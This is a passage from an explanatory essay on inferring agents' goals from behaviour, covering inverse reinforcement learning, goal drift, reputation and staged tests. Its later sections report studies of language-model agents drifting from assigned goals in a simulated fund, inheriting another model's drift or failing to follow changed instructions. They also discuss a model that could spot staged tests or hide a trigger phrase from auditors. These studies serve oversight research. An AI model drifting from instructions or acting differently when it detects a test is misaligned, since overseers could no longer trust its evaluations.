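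Under these conditions, the trade-off between goal and belief disappears. Trainees with the same goal end up choosing alike even if they started with different beliefs, while goals from different equivalence classes still predict different choices. The observer still has to know α, so the problem of unknown rationality returns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that real people may never estimate their rewards perfectly. Since choices reveal only differences between rewards, the researchers fix the sum of the rewards in advance. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward can also be identified exactly if the observer knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state.

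The second assumption is that the learner's average loss, compared with always taking the best option, tends to zero. A noisy optimiser with a fixed α doesn't satisfy this assumption, because it keeps choosing worse options at a steady rate. If a learner satisfies it, an observer can in general learn which option is best but not how much better it is. To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a learner that always takes the first option. Its behaviour fits both a reward that values only that option and a reward that values all options equally.

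This doesn't contradict the result of Guo and colleagues, whose observer knows the learner's algorithm and can use the timing of its choices. They also give an example of a learner whose timing reveals nothing. It explores at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to the option with the best average. Its average loss tends to zero, but it stops exploring at the same time whether the gap is large or small. Observers watching such a trainee could tell goal A from goal S, since the two goals favour different methods, but not how large a bonus would persuade the trainee to switch methods.

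If exploration stops even earlier, observers may not learn which goal the trainee has. Suppose the trainee tries matching by number on the first day and by amount on the second, then always uses the method with the better average, staying with the current one if the averages are equal. If the first day goes badly, the average for matching by number stays at zero and the trainee never returns to it. This happens to one in ten trainees with goal A and to four in ten with goal S.

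If an observer knows this rule and sees a trainee match by number once and then by amount for the next forty years, the observer therefore gets only 2 bits of evidence for S in total. An observer who starts at 32 to 1 for A finishes at 8 to 1 for A, and one who starts at 32 to 1 for S finishes at 128 to 1 for S. An observer who assumes the trainee is competent gets about 3.2 bits for S every day after the first, and becomes certain of S even when the goal is A.

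Acting on that certainty can stop the exploration. Chan and colleagues consider an assistant that always takes the option the learner has asked for most often. This works if the learner already knows what is best. But if the learner always asks for the option with the best average so far, they prove that the pair can settle on the worse option forever, because the learner keeps asking for what it has seen work and the assistant never gives it anything else.

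## What if the agent's goal changes while it is observed?

The trainee in the last section changed methods but wanted correct accounts throughout. A bookkeeper's goal can also change. A bookkeeper may work carefully for some years, get bored and just want to finish quickly, then become interested in the accounts again under a new manager. Researchers call this goal drift, and the observers don't see when the goal changes.

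They can treat the current goal as a hidden state that may change at every step. In a hidden Markov model, the next state depends only on the present one, and the observers see signs of the state but never the state itself. Suppose the bookkeeper has goal A or goal S each week, and switches to the other between one week and the next with probability 1/100. Each week brings one mismatched invoice. As before, the bookkeeper rings the supplier 95 per cent of the time under A and 20 per cent under S, so a call multiplies the odds for A by 4.75. The observers then allow for a switch. If the odds for A this week are o, the odds for next week are

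(0.99 o + 0.01) / (0.01 o + 0.99),

which stays below 99 however large o is.

The table shows two observers' odds for A over a run of calls. The first observer starts at 32 to 1 for A and the second at 32 to 1 for S.

| Calls in a row | Fixed goal, first observer | Fixed goal, second observer | Changing goal, first observer | Changing goal, second observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0.03 | 32 | 0.03 |
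| 5 | 77,000 | 76 | 370 | 67 |
| 10 | 187 million | 183,000 | 371 | 371 |

If the goal is fixed, the first observer's odds are always 1,024 times the second's. If it can change, their odds converge within ten weeks, but neither can become certain. Both observers' odds level off at 371 to 1, a probability of 99.7 per cent, and even a thousand more calls wouldn't raise them. The possibility that the goal has changed lowers that probability to 98.7 per cent before the next invoice.

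The posterior doesn't settle at this ceiling either. One missed call lowers the probability of A to 83 per cent, and a second in a row lowers it to 23 per cent, although a bookkeeper with goal A will occasionally miss two in a row.

This sensitivity is useful when the goal does change. After ten years of calls at the usual rate, an observer who assumes a fixed goal has about 1,000 bits of evidence for A. If the bookkeeper then switches to S and stays there, this observer needs another seven years to return to even odds. An observer who allows for switches will usually notice within a few weeks, because old evidence is only weakly relevant to the current goal. If all this observer knew was that the goal was A a hundred weeks ago, they would now give A a probability of only 57 per cent.

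### Forgetting the first prior

Engineers who track a hidden state call the running posterior over its present value a filter. A filter is stable if observers with different initial priors end up with the same posterior. *Discrete time nonlinear filters with informative observations are stable* (van Handel, 2008) gives two reasons to expect stability. The state's present value may depend less and less on its starting value, or the observations may be informative enough that the initial prior no longer matters.

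In the example, the possibility of switching alone would shrink the gap between the observers' probabilities by 2 per cent a week, from 94 percentage points to 12 after a hundred weeks. Reading the ledger shrinks it much faster. Near the ceiling, each call reduces the gap between their odds to about a fifth of its previous size. Observers can take longer to agree about a hidden quantity that never changes. Van Handel shows that two observers' posteriors for a constant measured with noise approach each other no faster than 1/n, where n is the number of measurements.

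*Observability and nonlinear filtering* (van Handel, 2007) covers the second reason. Van Handel calls a model observable if different priors over the initial state always give different probabilities for the whole record. He proves that the filter is stable if the model is observable and the possible states form a compact set, as any finite list of goals does. The observers must share the model of how goals change and produce actions, and the second observer must not rule out any initial goal that the first allows.

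The proof starts from an argument like Blackwell and Dubins's, which shows that the observers' forecasts of the record merge. In a hidden Markov model, an observer's forecast depends on the past only through the filter. If different filters always imply different forecasts, observers whose forecasts have nearly merged must have nearly the same filter, so they agree about the current goal. In *Uniform observability of hidden Markov models and filter stability for unstable signals*, van Handel (2008) describes this as merging of opinions "with partial information".

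The last step can fail when there are infinitely many possible states. In van Handel's counterexample, a hidden quantity grows exponentially, and the observers see only noisy measurements of its reciprocal. The signal fades so fast that even an infinite record contains limited information about the starting value, so the observers' priors over that value continue to affect their beliefs however long they watch.

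*Stochastic Observability and Filter Stability under Several Criteria* (2018) points out that when records arrive in steps, such as weekly ledgers, observability directly gives merging only of the predictor, meaning the observers' probabilities for next week's state before they see next week's entries. This limitation makes no difference in the bookkeeper example, because an entry multiplies both observers' odds by the same factor, which is never more than 16.

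### The prior over changes

Goals A and T predict the same entries as long as no transfer goes unguarded, so a model with only those two goals isn't observable, but the filter can still be stable. For finitely many states observed through noise in continuous time, van Handel proves that the filter is stable exactly when every initial difference that can't be detected from the record dies out through the switching itself.

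Suppose a bookkeeper with goal A acquires goal T with probability 1/1,000 each week, and one with T reverts to A with probability 1/100. The observers who initially gave T probabilities of 0.05 and 0.67 will both put it at about 9 per cent after ten years, even if they have seen no decisive action. That figure comes entirely from the two switching probabilities. Two observers who reversed those probabilities, believing bookkeepers are ten times as likely to turn dishonest as to reform, would agree on 91 per cent after seeing the same ledger. Each pair's estimate now depends on its prior over how goals change rather than its prior over the initial goal.

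When changes are visible and fairly common, observers can learn how often they happen. Suppose one observer thinks the probability of a switch between A and S is 1/100 a week, and another thinks it is 1/10,000. If switches are easy to see in the ledger, each one gives about 6.6 bits of evidence for the higher rate, and ten years without one give 7.5 bits for the lower. But if the two rates are 1/10,000 and 1/1,000,000, ten years without a switch give less than a tenth of a bit. The record also gives little evidence about kinds of change that haven't had a chance to occur, such as a change in the bookkeeper's goal after a promotion.

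### Replacements that nobody sees

In the model of Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, the firm's type never changes, and customers eventually discover when an ordinary firm is posing as a hard-working one. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, study what happens when a new player may replace the long-lived player at random, without the other players seeing it.

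Ekmekci and colleagues prove lower bounds on the long-lived player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium, both at the start and after any history that can occur. As the player becomes more patient and replacements become rarer, at suitable rates, both bounds approach the Stackelberg payoff, which the player could earn by publicly committing to its best strategy. This result requires the other players to consider a rich enough set of types. The conditions on the rates hold if the game is played very frequently.

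The possibility of replacement can make a bad reputation repairable. Suppose someone new takes over the firm with probability 1/1,000 each week, and one newcomer in ten is hard-working. However badly the firm has behaved, customers then start each week assigning a probability of at least 1/10,000 to its being hard-working. If a good product is twice as likely from a hard-working firm as from an ordinary one, fourteen good products in a row raise that probability above one half. An ordinary firm with a ruined reputation may therefore find it worth the effort to rebuild it.

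Observers of such a firm never finish learning, because its type may change soon after they work it out. The bounds concern the firm's earnings, so we can't infer from them how often an ordinary firm slacks. But they mean that observers who think types can change shouldn't rely on the permanent exposure that Cripps and his co-authors prove.

### Mice with changing rewards

Several research groups have fitted changing goals to real behaviour. In 2021 Amarildo Likmeta and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to experts whose aims shift over time, including the operators who release water from Lake Como. In 2022 Zoe Ashwood and colleagues studied mice exploring a labyrinth. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes their method as building the reward from a few "goal maps", each of which assigns values to places, and letting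 the weight of each map vary smoothly over time. The 2023 paper instead assumes that the reward jumps from one function to another. It applies its method to mice choosing between two options whose payoffs change, and reports reward functions that researchers can interpret.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) first infers recurring patterns of behaviour and how strongly each is present at a given time, then uses them to infer the rewards. Its experiments include simulations with known rewards, mice in a maze, and mice moving freely. Inferring the rewards requires a quantity that can be computed only when there are finitely many situations and actions, so the paper checks the inferred rewards only in experiments that meet this condition, which excludes the one with freely moving mice.

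*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) emphasises that allowing the reward to change makes the inference more ambiguous. When the bookkeeper's rewards for checking and skipping were constant, two of the four numbers stayed free. If the rewards can change every week, two numbers stay free each week, or 104 in a year. A bookkeeper who checks 90 per cent of the time might enjoy checking until June and then care only about orderly accounts, with the rewards set so that a check is always worth 2.20 more than skipping.

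The paper's remedy is to build structure into the prior, for example by preferring rewards that switch as seldom as possible. Ashwood's smooth weights have a similar effect. These priors are reasonable for mice that gradually become less thirsty or suddenly give up on an option, but two researchers who choose different priors can infer different histories of goals from the same mouse's behavior.

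### Language models that drift from instructions

Experimenters can assign an AI agent a goal and then watch for departures from it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one of two goals, maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and the available stocks made these goals conflict. In one setting, the agent then came under pressure from news items and stakeholder emails to pursue the other goal, but was never ordered to switch.

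The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal in an undisturbed run, minus the same share in the test. If the two shares are 80 and 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. Over 20 runs per condition, agents that were simply told to maximise profits had average scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its only goal reduced drift significantly for every model.

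In a harder setting, the agent had instructions to pursue profit first, as a means to cutting emissions, and to return to that goal once the fund reached a target. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps in the first phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held.

Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were copying their own earlier behaviour. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

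Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Inherited Goal Drift* with newer models, most of them from 2025. Under pressure alone, all of these models showed practically no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already run for 30 steps while drifting from the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Some of the others identified the correct goal but failed to pursue it.

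Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt didn't explicitly say the whole budget included stocks already held, and stopped drifting when the prompt made this explicit. An observer who took its unsold stocks as evidence of a different goal would have missed that it had misunderstood the instructions.

In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instructions to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The experimenters count the failure to switch as drift, since the agent departs from its current instructions. Someone who saw only the trades would instead conclude that the models that failed to switch had kept their goal and the others had changed theirs. But the models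 that switched may have had one goal all along, to follow their current instructions.

In these experiments, a prompt assigns the goals. Arike and colleagues recommend testing whether the results also hold for goals that a model acquires in training.

### A changed goal or a conditional one

Any history of changing goals can be rewritten as a single fixed goal. Let Rₜ be the agent's reward function at time t, and define

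R*(s, t) = Rₜ(s).

A bookkeeper whose goal changes from correct accounts (A) to quick work (S) on 1 June acts the same each day as one whose goal was always to keep correct accounts until 1 June and work quickly afterwards.

A bookkeeper with a conditional goal and one whose goal changes can act differently when an action is useful only after the change. Suppose that in May each can spend an evening setting up shortcuts that will save time from June but cause errors. The bookkeeper with the conditional goal has a reason to do it, but the other has none if she still cares only about the accounts and doesn't foresee the change. If no such opportunity comes up, or if she does foresee the change and prepares for it, an observer can't tell the two apart from the ledger.

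A simplicity prior barely separates the two hypotheses when the goal changes only once. Both have to include a description of A, a description of S and some account of when one replaces the other. Naming one week out of ten years takes 9 bits. A model of random drift with a switching probability of 1/100 doesn't name the week, but it gives that particular history a probability of about 2^(−14), which is equivalent to 14 bits. The two accounts therefore differ by only about 5 bits, and a different switching probability or description language could easily reverse the order.

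Changes that repeat are easier to explain. Suppose the bookkeeper is careless every Friday afternoon and careful again every Monday, and there are enough invoices to make this obvious. If we explain the two weekly switches by random drift, with a probability of 1/100 per half-day, each switch adds 6.6 bits to the explanation. The fixed goal "correct accounts except on Friday afternoons" predicts both switches, so it saves about 13 bits a week. Even if the exception took 300 bits to describe, the fixed goal would be the shorter explanation within 23 weeks.

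Goal T depends on an event that may happen only once, so observers get no such repetition. If the bookkeeper one day takes an unguarded transfer, the bookkeeper may have had goal T from the start, or had goal A until seeing the money changed it. Both explanations fit the honest years and the theft, so observers will divide their probability between them much as they would have beforehand. The firm still has to choose a successor. If the bookkeeper had goal T all along, the firm should screen applicants more carefully, but if the opportunity changed the goal, a well-screened successor might steal too.

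## Can the observer settle the matter by choosing the evidence?

So far the firm has waited for an unguarded transfer to come up. It could also stage one by asking the bank to hold the money and then letting a large payment skip the second signature. A theft would then reveal the bookkeeper's goal and cost the firm nothing.

When such gaps opened by accident, about once in 100,000 payments, an observer who started at 32 to 1 for goal T needed about 120 years to reach 1,000 to 1 for goal A. If the firm stages one gap a week, and the bookkeeper can't tell it from an accident, the observer gets the same 15 bits of evidence in 15 weeks, because each staged gap is as informative as an accidental one.

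### Redesigning the agent's world

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh consider an observer who can redesign the environment completely. The agent is a perfect optimiser whose reward depends only on its current state. The observer decides where each action leads and then sees what the agent does.

Suppose there are eight states. The observer first groups them into pairs and lets the agent either stay or move to the other state of the pair. Its choices show which state of each pair it prefers. One environment tests all four pairs at once, so three environments are enough to find the best state, and three more find the worst. In each of the other six states, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. The observer offers a better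 gamble next time if the agent stays, and a worse one if it gambles.

Each new environment halves the range of possible values for all six states. If the worst state counts as 0 and the best as 1, six of these environments locate every value to within 0.01 and bring the total to twelve. For d states and an error of at most ε, the number of environments needed grows only in proportion to log(d/ε).

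The observer still can't learn the scale of the rewards, or any constant added to them, from any environment, so the observer has to choose what counts as 0 and 1. A constant reward still fits every choice the agent makes, so Amin and Singh require the method to succeed only for agents that care about something.

Unlike the convergence theorems, this procedure sets a limit on how many environments are needed. After twelve environments, all observers have ruled out the same rewards, and the range left for each state's reward is less than 0.02 wide. If none of them had ruled out the true reward beforehand, their estimates for each state differ by less than 0.02, however different their priors were.

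But the procedure relies on the agent never picking the worse option. If it does so 5 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in six rounds of gambles is about one in four, and a single mistake permanently confines the search for that state's value to the wrong half of the remaining range. The observer could repeat each test, but would then have to know how often the agent makes mistakes.

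Amin and Singh accept that such complete control is unrealistic, so they also tested an observer who can only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best of many methods still had an error above 5 on some square. A method that chose each new maze to rule out as many possible rewards as it could reduced the largest error to about 0.27 after 25 mazes. With 25 random mazes, the largest error was about 0.97, a level the chosen mazes had reached after 16. This choice of mazes depends on how the observer weights the possible rewards, so two observers with different priors might build different mazes.

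### Learning from corrections

An observer can also offer bonuses instead of moving walls. In the model of Amin and colleagues, the observer chooses what each task adds to the agent's lasting reward. Suppose the agent can stay in its present state or move to a reference state worth zero. If it stays for a bonus of 0.3 but not for 0.2, its lasting reward for the present state lies between −0.3 and −0.2. If all the rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven such tasks are enough to estimate them all to within 0.01, however many states there are. The observer still cannot tell whether the same constant has been added to every reward.

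They also study a learner that can't choose its tasks. Suppose software plans the bookkeeper's work, and the bookkeeper steps in with the right plan whenever the software's plan would lose more than ε per step on average. The software keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and plans as if the one at its centre were true. Each correction rules out the half of the ellipsoid on one side of the centre. The software then fits a new ellipsoid around the remaining half, and its volume is smaller by at least a fixed factor. Since the candidates very close to the truth always survive, this can't go on forever. The number of mistakes is at most

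2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε),

where d is the number of rewards to learn. With seven rewards and ε = 0.01, that is about 780 mistakes, whether the software plans a thousand tasks or a billion. Amin and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε) in the worst case.

Like Solomonoff's bound on forecasting errors, this one doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. If the tasks are all alike, the software may copy the first correction and make no more mistakes, without learning the rest of the reward.

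### When two environments are enough

A noisy optimiser reveals more in each environment, but its policy in a single one still leaves the value of each state free, as Cao and colleagues proved. Changing those values by a function w₁ changes the inferred reward by the left side of the equation below. In a second environment, with its own discount factor and its own effects of actions, the changes that leave behaviour alone have the form on the right. A change goes unnoticed in both environments only if it can take both forms:

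w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) w₂(s′).

If this holds for every state and action only when w₁ or w₂ is constant, the two environments determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows how to check this condition by computer. The coefficients of the equation form a matrix, and with n states the reward is identifiable exactly when the rank of the matrix (the number of independent equations) is 2n − 1.

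The table shows how often the bookkeepers with the checking, order and rescue goals check accounts that start in order, in ordinary work and in two other environments.

| Goal | Ordinary work | Software always puts the accounts in order | Ordinary work, discount factor 0.8 instead of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Order | 90% | 50% | 88% |
| Rescue | 90% | 99% | 92% |

Ordinary work and the software together have rank 3, which is enough for two states. With the software, a check does not affect next week's accounts, so the rate of checking shows what the check itself is worth to the bookkeeper. In ordinary work a check is worth 2.20 in total, and the rest of that value must come from starting the next week with the accounts in order. This determines the number that ordinary work alone left free.

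Two different environments can also fail to settle the matter. Suppose two bookkeepers share a goal but work at different firms. At the first firm, a check raises the chance of orderly accounts next week by 80 percentage points, and the bookkeeper's discount factor is 0.9. At the second, a check raises it by 90 points and the discount factor is 0.8. Either way, a check's future benefit is 0.72 times the value of having the accounts in order. The observers get the same equation twice, so the rank is only 2 and they still can't tell a love of checking from a love of order.

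Even when the rank is high enough, the evidence can be weak. Suppose the true goal is checking and an observer starts with odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the order goal. With the software, the observer reaches even odds in about six weeks. If only the discount factor changes, reaching even odds takes about 14 years, because the two goals then predict 90 and 88 per cent. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies matter most when the equations are nearly redundant, as they are here.

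Rolland and colleagues prove that observing more environments can never reveal how much an agent values something that, like the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions and everything else. But observers may not need to know this to predict the best policy. In simulations of an agent crossing a windy grid, observers who had seen agents in four different wind patterns could predict the best policy in a new one, even though they still could not identify the reward.

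All these results assume that the agents share a reward. Two bookkeepers at different firms may have different goals. Watching one bookkeeper move between firms avoids this problem, provided the move doesn't change the bookkeeper's goal.

### Auditing a language model's objective

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tried to measure how evidence narrows an observer's beliefs about a language model's objective. They trained models to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward, so they knew the objective in advance. For each prompt, they paired a continuation by the trained model with one by the same model before this training. Their observer assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, and that the trained model's continuation usually has the higher reward. The observer starts with a Gaussian prior that puts every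 weight near zero and updates it in five rounds, each starting from the previous round's posterior.

They measured the spread of the posterior by the logarithm of its covariance determinant, which falls as the posterior narrows. For Llama-3.2-1B, it fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five. The inferred reward ranked the trained model's text higher in 76.0 per cent of pairs after one round and 75.2 per cent after five, so the narrower posterior was no more accurate on this test. The drop in the logarithm also looks larger than it is because the measure adds up over all the weights. If there were 2,000 weights, the standard deviation of each would have shrunk by only about 16 per cent on average.

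Splitting the data into rounds can't add information by itself. An exact Bayesian who sees the same pairs reaches the same posterior whether they arrive in one batch or five, so the extra narrowing must come from more data or from the approximation that Bou and colleagues use.

That approximation treats the weights as independent, which can hide ambiguity. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, so that the pairs reveal only the sum of their weights. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and a hundred measurements of the sum, each with an error of about 1, each weight should keep a standard deviation of 0.71, but the approximation gives 0.10. An observer using it would think both weights were nearly settled, even though the data hadn't distinguished between them.

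A more practical test supports the rewards inferred in later rounds. When Bou and colleagues trained the original model on the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training with the original classifier, and the text stayed coherent.

The sample leaves open how the model behaves on different kinds of prompts. A model that is polite except after some rare phrase produces the same pairs as one that is always polite, unless a prompt contains that phrase. Bou and colleagues divided up an existing set of prompts and left choosing new ones to future work. Their posterior could help choose them, since its uncertainty was a good guide to which texts came from prompts with irrelevant keywords added. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this uncertainty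 scored 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier.

### What the observer can't stage

Some decisive situations are too dangerous or expensive to create. A firm can stage an unguarded transfer, but it can't hand over control of the whole company to see whether the bookkeeper gives it back. An observer who uses an imitation instead can learn only about goals that lead to the same behaviour in the imitation and the real situation.

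A thief can also recognize that the transfers are staged. If unguarded transfers used to come once in eight years and now come every week, a thief has good reason to suspect a test. If the thief spots four in five staged transfers, like the AI system in the earlier example, the observer needs about 100 weeks to gather 15 bits of evidence, instead of 15 weeks.

New environments don't help with an unknown choice model either, since Armstrong and Mindermann's negated planner fits the behaviour in all of them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider the assumptions behind Amin and Singh's result unlikely to hold for language model agents. Such agents may see only part of their situation, and they don't reliably do what is best for their goal.

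### Evidence from inside the agent

Observers of an AI system can also look at its internal activity. If N is what they find there, the likelihood ratio becomes

P(D | A) / P(D | T) × P(N | D, A) / P(N | D, T).

If both goals predict the behaviour D equally well, the first ratio is 1, but the second may not be. Internal evidence could therefore distinguish between goals that no choice of environment can.

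Arghal and colleagues looked for such evidence in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that they instructed to move to a goal square on a grid. They gave the model the whole grid as text and compared its moves with the shortest routes. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity to reconstruct the map it was using.

The model's behaviour alone was ambiguous. On one kind of grid, it picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards the key. An observer might infer that it wanted keys, but Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

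The probe results suggested another explanation for many of the mistakes on ordinary grids. The probes identified about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly, and usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the grid reconstructed from the probes. The model may therefore have been pursuing the assigned goal with a mistaken map.

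This evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests. A blurred map will make some wrong moves look right by chance, especially on open grids where several moves lead towards the goal. Overall, the model's moves fitted the true grid better than the reconstructed one. Altering the activity in a single layer, at the positions the probes had read, didn't change the model's choices. The researchers could change them only by altering all the layers at once, at certain other positions. So they can't yet say that the decoded map is the one that guides the model.

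Observers need to know how often a probe is wrong to use it as evidence about a goal. Suppose a probe for goal T gives a positive reading for 90 per cent of agents that have the goal and for 5 per cent of those with goal A. A negative reading gives 3.2 bits of evidence for A. Observers who gave T probabilities of 0.05 and 0.67 would lower them to about 0.006 and 0.18. Running the same probe on the same agent again adds little if the probe's errors come from how the probe was built.

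Arghal and colleagues could train their probes because they knew the true grid. To train a probe for goal T, researchers need agents whose goals they already know, such as models they have deliberately given goal T. They then have to assume that a goal from ordinary training looks the same inside a model as one given deliberately. Two observers who disagree about that assumption will compute different likelihood ratios from the same probe reading.
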